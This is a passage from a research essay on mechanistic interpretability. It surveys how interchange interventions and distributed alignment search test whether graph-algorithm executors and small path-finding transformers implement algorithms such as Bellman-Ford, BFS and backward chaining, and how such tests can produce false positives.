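The most similar tests use transformers that follow a chain of steps. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. One task starts from an entity and follows a list of relations, such as "mother" and then "employer", to a final entity. The models were trained only on the final answers to chains of at most 11 relations. The algorithm's variable is the current entity after each relation, so swapping it should change the path through the rest of the chain.

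Liang and colleagues tested 64 chains of 14 relations. They replaced the network's state at position 5 with the state from a run that had the same relations but a different starting entity. The network then gave the answer that the algorithm predicts in 73.4% of cases, and the entity one step later matched the prediction in 90.6%. When they swapped at position 12, which is beyond the training length, this figure was 56.25%. So the network passes on the current entity, but less reliably as the chain gets longer.

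Because the two runs share their relations, the predicted answer is the same as the source's answer. The running example avoids this by changing the weight of b–c. The flaw probably matters little here, because each position in these transformers receives information only from earlier positions, so position 5 had no information about the later relations.

A second network, which received its inputs again in every loop, kept the current entity at the position where it outputs the answer, while the first network moved it along the chain. A tester who looked in the same place in both networks would wrongly conclude that one of them doesn't store the entity. This risk is lower in an executor because each node has its own vector.

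Liang and colleagues also found a direction in the second network that marks whether a relation has yet to be used. In chains of length 20, they replaced the 14th relation's state with the one it would have after use, and accuracy at that step dropped to 9.4%. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any intervention, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. They had estimated the direction only from positions 5 to 11, so it transferred to a position outside that range. Executors make this kind of transfer easy to test.

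Two other studies apply interchange interventions to step-by-step tasks. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used DAS to compare networks with counting programs. They transferred one program variable at a time, such as the current count, and checked whether the network continued its sequence from the new count. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer to trace a variable through a chain of assignments to the number at its root, which it did with over 99.9% accuracy. The study then changed the root number and swapped internal states to track where the information travels.

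None of these networks has to take a minimum over competing routes, the operation that distinguishes Bellman-Ford from simply following a chain.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A high IIA is only informative if a network that doesn't run the algorithm would score lower. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this fails if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

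- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a hidden state that identifies the input also determines everything an algorithm would compute from that input. A flexible map can therefore assign values of the algorithm's variables to each hidden state, as a lookup table would. After a swap, it can send the new combination of values to any hidden state that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to detect in the network.

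This theorem doesn't apply to the sparse shortest-path network if the map can use only the node values. After step 1, every graph with s–a at 2, s–b at 5 and no s–c edge has the values (2, 5, ∞), whatever its other weights, so different inputs share a hidden state. An ordinary executor has 128 numbers per node and may keep enough information for the theorem to apply.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) then showed that gradient descent can learn such maps. On the task of comparing two pairs, their most flexible map scored an IIA of over 80% on a small network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. On language models with random weights, the maps reached 100% in a task about who receives an object in a sentence. The maps also matched the algorithm to two trained models too small to have learned the task.

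Distances have many possible values, so a map would have to be more precise to fit a random executor by accident, but the tester cannot rule out an accidental fit.

IIA was low when these maps were tested on sentences containing names that had not appeared in their training. Sutter and colleagues (2025) describe their theorem as relying on a form of extreme overfitting, and it does not guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

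### Linear maps can mislead too

Most researchers restrict DAS to rotations or other linear maps. Such maps cannot store a lookup table, but DAS can still find the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe in *Parasite Features* (2026).

The unused gender neuron in their thought experiment could have a counterpart in an executor. Suppose that b's vector holds two numbers, its distance d and its number of neighbours p, and that the network never uses p. In the running graph after step 1, d is 5 and p is 3. In the source graph, d is also 5, but b's only neighbour is s, so p is 1. The tester describes the state with two new coordinates, z1 = p + d/2 and z2 = p, and swaps only z1:

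| | p | d | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Source | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Base after swapping z1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

Converting back gives d = 2·(3.5 − 3) = 1, and c ends up at 3. The distance in both graphs was 5, but the swap lowered it to 1 because b has a different number of neighbours in each graph. A tester could conclude that the network computes distances from neighbour counts. The network does use d, but d is connected to p only through the choice of coordinates.

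Sutter and colleagues (2026) prove that such a map exists under fairly weak conditions for a feature with two values. They need one direction along which the inputs fall into two clusters, each at least t_in away from zero, and another along which values above t_out or below −t_out determine the output. An invertible linear map can connect the two if

gap / spread > (max + t_out) / (2 · t_in)

The gap is the smallest distance between any state and the output threshold, and max is the largest size of any state along the output direction. The spread is the widest variation within a cluster along the first direction. If t_in is 2, t_out is 1 and max is 3, the gap only has to be larger than the spread. The two directions can be at right angles and have unrelated meanings.

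Their most worrying example involves the carry in two-digit addition, because a network could plausibly compute it. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone did not produce this change, but adding a linear map on two coordinates did.

The researchers then moved the model's state around the plane of those two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and the answer changed by ten along the other. The same method could also make the carry change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

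They also removed the two-dimensional subspace from the model, and its accuracy on sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13 points. The slightly larger loss means the subspace may play a small part, but the model doesn't depend on it much. Sutter and colleagues (2026) caution that models can compensate for missing parts, so a small loss is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not use the subspace.

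This gives testers a useful second check. If a subspace really holds b's distance, then removing it should make c's distance wrong.

### Several algorithms can pass at once

Even a network that contains real structure may match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two algorithms that compute XOR through different intermediate steps. Both reached an IIA of 100%, under a combined total of 159 different alignment maps.

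Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect map.

XOR is an extreme case because its two binary inputs have only four combinations, which give 16 base–source pairs. Graphs supply unlimited pairs and many possible outputs, so fewer wrong algorithms should pass the test. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer matches when they trained one network on several functions, up to four. This suggests that an executor's algorithms might be easier to identify if it is trained on several, though the experiment used very small networks.

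Testing more pairs does not help distinguish algorithms that share an intermediate state. A trivial algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final answer can also score well. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied DAS to GPT-2 small as it added three numbers. An algorithm with the complete sum as its only variable matched perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the model had not finished adding. The swapped subspace had up to 256 dimensions, enough to carry the inputs' whole effect on the answer.

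### Low scores on networks that run the algorithm

Restricting the map reduces false positives but can miss real variables. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) repeated the original DAS experiment on comparing pairs, linear maps scored well in the early layers but much worse in the third, while flexible maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer.

The third-layer result has two possible explanations. The network may still hold the two comparisons in a form that linear maps can't separate, which would make the low score a false negative. Or the network may already have merged them into its answer, in which case the score is correct and the flexible map is fitting comparisons that the layer no longer represents separately. IIA alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In the GPT-2 experiment, too, only the complete sum could be found in the last layer.

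Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to small recurrent networks that memorise a sequence by adding up vectors, where each vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. If the same symbol appears at two positions, both vectors lie on the same line, so no linear map can separate them.

A more basic difficulty for every executor is that any swap that changes a value creates a state that could never arise on the base graph, because that graph completely determines Bellman-Ford's values. In the running example, the swap gives b a distance of 1 although every route to it is longer. Bellman-Ford handles this state, but a network may not, because it was never trained on such states.

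Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They distinguish harmless changes, which don't affect the rest of the network, from pernicious ones, which activate behaviour that normal inputs never trigger. The risk seems moderate for an executor, because a processor updates each node from its own state and its neighbours' messages, and b's state would look normal if b had one more neighbour that offered a short route. A tester can reduce the risk further by avoiding extreme swaps, such as giving b a distance far outside the training range.

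### Replies to the objections

The debate about false positives predates the theorem about flexible maps. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a subspace can activate a dormant part of a network and create an illusion of an explanation. They proposed splitting the swapped direction into the part that later weights ignore and the part that those weights use. If the effect mostly disappears when only the used part is swapped, they consider the explanation an illusion.

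Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that this test can reject a correct explanation. Their counterexample uses Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which copies its input x into two of three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and multiplies the units by 0, 2 and 1 to get the output x. The third unit carries the answer, and swapping its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly changes the output to 5. Swapping only the part of the third unit's direction that later weights use gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the unit as an illusion.

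This is a good reply to the argument that a swap must avoid directions the network ignores, but it does not answer *Parasite Features*, because a parasite feature can rely on a direction that the network uses for something else. A further objection is that the alignment map creates the connection between the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the IIA in the disputed experiments was between 0.0% and 4.2%, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard that as a failure to find anything, not as a misleading success. In their view, an IIA of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful description under the interventions tested, but it leaves open what other interventions would show.

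Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem about flexible maps in their response to it. On their account, a network does implement, in a minimal sense, any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map would let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such match explains the network. A good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs and after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

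Their position moves the argument from the definition of implementation to the quality of the evidence. Sutter and colleagues (2025) also consider generalisation crucial, and their own map failed on new names. But the maps that found parasite features also worked on test prompts outside their training data, so testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough. A stronger test for executors would change the graph size, weight range, node and step all at once.

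### Calibrating the test on known networks

Before applying DAS to an ordinary executor, a tester could apply it to networks for which the right verdict is known. Two of these should pass and two should fail:

| Network | Algorithm to test for | Correct verdict | What the wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled Bellman-Ford network | Bellman-Ford | Match | The method misses a variable with its own slot |
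| Sparse shortest-path network | Bellman-Ford | Match, up to a constant factor | The method fails on trained weights |
| Executor with random weights | Bellman-Ford | No match | The map can supply the algorithm itself |
| Network with the BFS shortcut | BFS | No match | The test pairs do not separate BFS from the shortcut |

The compiled networks of Saldyt and Kambhampati hold the distance in the first of four numbers, so intervening on one direction should be enough for an IIA near 100%. Swapping the predecessor slot should leave all distances unchanged. To make the search harder, the tester can rotate every vector at the end of each step and undo the rotation at the start of the next. This keeps the network's behaviour the same, but the distance no longer sits in a single number. A method that passes only the unrotated version can't be trusted on trained networks.

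The sparse network runs only as many steps as its training labels cover. With two steps, its outputs for the running example should be (2, 3, 7) without the swap and (2, 1, 3) with it. Both networks that should pass are easy cases for the test because their state holds little besides the algorithm's variables. A network trained with interventions would have denser weights, but its training optimises the score that the test measures.

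Random networks show how much of the IIA comes from the map and the architecture. The tester should train a separate map for each random network, using the same map type, k and number of pairs as for the real executor. A random message-passing network still moves information along the graph's edges, so its score might be above chance even with a linear map.

The BFS shortcut tests the choice of pairs. Assume again that the shortcut's cut-off is a distance of about 9.04. Let the base be the running graph without the edge s–b, so b is not reached after step 1 and c is not reached after step 2. The source graph has the edge s–b, so b is reached after step 1. Under BFS, swapping b's state from the source into the base should make c reached after step 2.

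If s–b weighs 5 in the source, the swap gives c a distance of 5 + 2 = 7, which is below the cut-off. The network classifies c as reached, as BFS predicts, so this swap doesn't distinguish the shortcut from BFS. If s–b weighs 12, c gets a distance of 14 and the network classifies it as not reached, although BFS still predicts that it is reached.

The networks that should pass are also useful for testing wrong algorithms. The compiled Bellman-Ford network should not match an algorithm that counts edges instead of adding weights. If a map makes it match, a high score for Bellman-Ford on an unknown executor is weak evidence.

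These results let the tester interpret the score of an executor trained on CLRS traces. An IIA of 90% would be weak evidence that the executor follows the algorithm if a random network scored 85% with the same kind of map, but strong evidence if the random network scored 20% and the compiled network scored 95%. The tester should also break the score down by step and by distance. The Bellman-Ford network that Mirjanić and colleagues studied went wrong on long distances, so a single average could hide the range of distances over which it does follow the algorithm.

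## What carries over to networks trained only on answers

Interpretability researchers mostly want to study networks, such as language models, that were not trained on the steps of a known algorithm. Small transformers trained from scratch to find paths in graphs are a useful intermediate case. Their task has textbook solutions, but they are trained only on answers, so they can learn any method that works.

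Some of these networks learn to output only the next node on the path, and others learn to write out the whole path. The whole path often reveals no more about the steps than the next node does. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains why, using star-shaped graphs in which the network must write out the arm that ends at a given target. During training the network receives the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up a single edge. Only the first node requires working back from the target. A path also omits the routes that a search tried and abandoned, which a trace records.

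### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists a tree's edges in shuffled order, followed by a goal (always a leaf) and the root. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal. It got the complete path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

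They conclude that it uses backward chaining, which starts at the goal and climbs towards the root. Take a tree in which s leads to a and d, a leads to b, and b leads to c, with c as the goal. The network chooses the first step from s like this:

1. Layer 1 adds each edge's parent to the token for its child, so the token for b also holds a. It also copies the goal, c, to the last position, where the network makes its prediction.
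2. Layer 2 looks up the parent of c and adds b to the last position.
3. Layer 3 adds a, and layer 4 adds s.
4. The last position now holds the whole route from c up to s, so the next step must be a.

Six layers can climb five levels in this way. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which amounts to an interchange intervention where the algorithm predicts no change. For layer 3, they replaced the attention output with its value on a different tree that has the same node two levels above the goal. If the layer only looks up that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all its performance.

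An attention head with no effect on the output would also pass this test. But the test did fail on longer paths, where the replacements in the last two layers made the network confidently wrong, so those layers must do something other than climb.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes, stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and later merges them. Replacing the states at those positions after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. As a fallback, the network favours children of the current node that are not leaves, since a path can't continue past a leaf. The evidence for this fallback comes from the weights and from probes (small classifiers trained to read information out of the hidden states), not from interventions.

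The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training inputs were shuffled. Whether backward chaining in a tree counts as search is also debatable, because no node has more than one parent and so there is only one route up.

### Growing sets of reachable nodes

When nodes can have several parents, working backwards also requires choosing which edge to follow. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output only the next node. The networks they analysed had six layers and 16 numbers per token, and were trained on 883 million graphs with up to 41 nodes.

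Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. Most simple random graphs require only one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did badly on graphs that required five. A second network, trained on graphs designed to defeat simple heuristics, with the required lookahead spread evenly up to 20 steps, was almost perfect on every test. When the training graphs required at most 12 steps, the network could also handle 13 and 14 but no more.

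Saparov and colleagues propose that each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. On the chain s → a → b → c → d, this is how far the information at s would extend, compared with BFS:

| After step | Reached by BFS from s | Stored at s with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a, b | a, b |
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c, d |

In step 3, s copies the set that b has built, which contains c and d. The range can double at every layer, as when a program repeatedly squares a matrix of connections. An executor that passes messages only along edges can't double its range this way.

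To find the merges, Saparov and colleagues set each attention weight to zero or to a large value, one at a time, and kept the weights whose change affected the prediction. They then altered parts of the input to see which nodes each important attention step depended on. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path to the final prediction. Of 2,000 test inputs, the method explained almost all for the trained networks, but it did not find the algorithm in a network with random weights.

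The control shows that the method doesn't find merging everywhere, but not whether it can distinguish merging from other learned procedures. The analysis discarded any attention step that didn't fit its two categories, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other heuristics as well. Many of the merges were smaller than they could have been, and a network that extended its sets by only one node per layer would also perform small merges. But six such layers would cover only about 12 steps even if they worked from both ends, and the network handled 20, so it probably merges some larger sets.

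With 14 training runs per graph size, the share of eight-layer networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not learn it more reliably. Writing out a depth-first search step by step made the task easier, but networks that did this still struggled as the graphs grew. A failed run might contain no general algorithm for an interpretability method to find.

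Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove a more positive result in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. Given suitable training data, a two-layer transformer learns to execute depth-first search and generalises to unseen graphs. But these data are step-by-step traces, so the networks are executors, and the guarantee does not extend to networks trained only on answers.

### A shortest-path method from outside the textbooks

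In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in unweighted, connected graphs of three to ten nodes. The networks reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of dynamic programming, the family of algorithms that includes Bellman-Ford. They instead describe a method they believe is new, Spectral Line Navigation.

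The method gives every edge a position in space, so that edges close together in the graph tend to be close together there. It first builds the line graph, in which each original edge becomes a node and two of these nodes are joined if their edges share an endpoint. The positions come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the line graph's connections, taking those with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. For the running graph without its weights, one eigenvector is enough. Scaled so that its largest entry is 1, it gives:

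| Edge | s–a | s–b | a–b | b–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

To get from s to c, the method compares the edges at s with the edges at c. The edge s–b is at distance 1 from b–c, while s–a is at distance 2, so the path goes to b. At b, the edge b–c contains the target, so the next node is c. BFS finds the same path without computing a position for any edge.

Cohen and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence. Some attention heads in the second layer focus on edges that contain the current node or the target, as the method requires. In the network with four heads, distances between the internal vectors for edges correlate at 0.92 with distances between the edges' spectral positions. An ordinary program that runs the method scores 99.32%, close to the network's score. Finally, a network using this method should need more numbers per token than the graph has edges, and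 a ten-node graph has at most 45 edges. Networks with 64 or more numbers per token learned the task, but one with 32 did not until the researchers limited the graphs to 25 edges.

None of this evidence comes from changing the network's internal states. Any procedure that places nearby edges close together could produce a similar correlation, and small networks often fail at harder tasks for other reasons. The similar accuracy is weak evidence because BFS would score 100%, which is also close to 99.42%. The program used one eigenvector for about 80% of graphs and more for the rest. If the researchers chose that number by checking which one gave the right path, 99.32% overstates what the method could do by itself. A more direct test would be to replace one edge's internal vector with another's and check whether the path changes as the method predicts.

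It would also help to check whether the method and the network fail on the same graphs. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) does this for DT-Net, a network that solves mazes, by comparing it with dead-end filling, an algorithm that blocks off corridors that lead nowhere until only the route is left. The two gave the same output on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including some where dead-end filling gives a wrong answer. Shared errors are much more informative than shared successes, but they aren't direct evidence about internal states. Networks trained on more varied mazes were more accurate overall, but their predictions were harder to match to any algorithm.

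*NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze network. In pictures of how its state changes over time, the network appears to work inwards from dead ends.

### One architecture, different training graphs

The same kind of network can learn either an algorithm or a shortcut, depending on its training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to determine which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. The networks got nearly every graph completely right when tested on random 20-node graphs like those in training, but almost none when tested on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains.

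Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer. They prove that with L layers it can identify connected nodes up to 3^L edges apart by computing powers of the graph's connection matrix. Two layers can therefore cover 9 edges, the length of each chain, so the model fails despite having enough capacity. Random graphs sometimes contain connected nodes that are too far apart for the matrix method, so training favours a cruder rule that predicts a connection when both nodes have many neighbours. This rule fails on two separate cliques (groups in which every node neighbours every other), because every node has many neighbours but no path joins the groups.

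When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the network's range from training, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a solution that also worked on the chains. In a one-layer version of the simplified network, they could separate the weights into a part that follows edges and a part that counts neighbours. Training only on graphs within range raised the edge-following part's share to nearly 100%. This is good evidence about what the simplified network learned, though they based it on the weights and did not swap internal states.

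Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, find a similar sensitivity when every training problem needs the same number of steps. Their networks are given a star graph and must name the first node on the arm that leads to the target. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned this for arms three steps long but not four. Fine-tuned versions of the language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five steps but not six. Yet GPT-4o fine-tuned on five-step problems performed above chance on arms up to eight steps long, although it could not learn arms longer than five steps when trained on them directly. When the models could write out the steps, they learned twenty-step problems within 20 training updates.

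In cases with at least three arms, the small transformer's attention concentrated on the correct arm when it solved the case and spread evenly over all arms when it failed. This pattern fits a procedure that works back from the target, but it is only a correlation.

A network can also memorise a graph instead of reading the one in its input. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer transformers to find paths in pieces of one larger graph. When the larger graph had ten nodes, the networks first memorised all of it and only later learned to use just the edges in their input. Circuit tracing, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to a prediction, showed the networks combining the tokens of relevant edges. In a similar experiment, *GraphGhost* (2025) attributes a five-layer transformer's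 path-finding to associations between tokens rather than to an explicit logical structure.

### Interventions and correlations

These studies propose quite different procedures, and the strength of the evidence varies as much:

| Study | Training target | Proposed procedure | Evidence from inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Whole path in a tree | Climb from the goal, merge partial paths | Interventions, with probes for the fallback |
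| Saparov and colleagues | Next node | Merge sets of reachable nodes | Interventions on attention weights and inputs |
| Cohen and colleagues | Whole shortest path | Compare spectral positions of edges | Attention patterns and correlations |
| Ye and colleagues | Connected pairs | Matrix powers or neighbour counts | Weights, in a simplified transformer |
| Xu, Jettkant and Ruis | First node of the path | Work back from the target | Attention patterns |
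| Dai and colleagues | Whole path | Combine edges, recall a memorised graph | Attribution |

The main tests in the first two rows show which internal parts matter and what information they depend on, but not whether a swap produces a specific new answer, as the Bellman-Ford swap on the running graph would.

Correlations can mislead because a network may hold information that it doesn't use in the form the researcher found. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) notes that earlier researchers could use linear probes to identify features of a maze but struggled to intervene on them. So the claim that Cohen's network runs an unfamiliar algorithm is less certain than the claim that Brinkmann's climbs trees, even though the spectral method closely matches the overall accuracy.

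### What a test on executors is worth

A method that fails on a compiled Bellman-Ford network should not be trusted on an unfamiliar transformer, unless a quirk of the test network caused the failure. The small gradients may have caused such a failure in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

Training on answers sometimes produces a textbook algorithm, which also strengthens the case for using executors. The sparse shortest-path network that He and colleagues studied is one example, and backward chaining and matrix powers are standard methods too.

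Passing the test is worth less, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a method classifies networks as searching or not searching. The chance that a network it flags really does search is

p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )

Here p is the share of networks that search, t is the share of searching networks that the method flags, and f is the share of other networks that it flags by mistake. Researchers can measure t and f on networks whose algorithm is known. If t is 90%, f is 10% and half of all networks search, a flagged network has a 90% chance of searching. If only one network in twenty searches, that chance drops to 32%, with the same t and f. Researchers can't estimate p from executors, because they chose which algorithm to train them on.

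Even t and f carry over only if the networks are similar in the ways that affect the method, and there are reasons to doubt this. Brinkmann's network stores partial paths at commas, so a search limited to each node's own token would miss them. Its last two layers also change their role on long paths, whereas an executor reuses one processor throughout.

A larger network state gives a flexible alignment map more room to match an algorithm that the network doesn't run. This is less of a problem for these small transformers than for a large language model, whose state is far bigger. Brinkmann's transformer has 128 numbers per token, as many as the usual executor has per node.

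In practice, the most serious difference is that someone testing an executor knows which algorithm to look for. Someone who tested Cohen's network for BFS, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford would have left out the spectral method, because nobody had described it. If the spectral account is right, none of the three is correct, and choosing the best-scoring one would give a wrong answer however well the test had distinguished them in executors.

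Such cases would be fairly easy to include in the calibration. The simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues is a good candidate because they prove that it computes matrix powers when every weight matrix is the identity. When trained on graphs beyond its range, the same architecture relies on neighbour counts instead. A tester could give a method both networks and a list of algorithms that omits the right one, then count how often the method still picks an algorithm from the list.

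It is also unclear what the method should flag. A detector developed on BFS executors might look for a frontier, the set of nodes that the search has just reached. Saparov's networks build reachable sets for every node at once, and Brinkmann's network climbs without comparing alternatives. All of these networks solve what people would call search problems, but none keeps the frontier of a single search. Estimating t or f for such a detector requires first deciding whether these networks count as searching.

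The path-finding studies don't provide an estimate of p either. Saparov and colleagues looked inside networks that had reached nearly perfect accuracy, and Brinkmann and colleagues studied one successful network, so neither sample represents what training usually produces. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest there may be no general rate to estimate. Removing some of the training graphs changed which procedure their networks learned, so any value of p would apply only to a particular architecture and training data. For a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody has a comparable way to work out which data would favour search.
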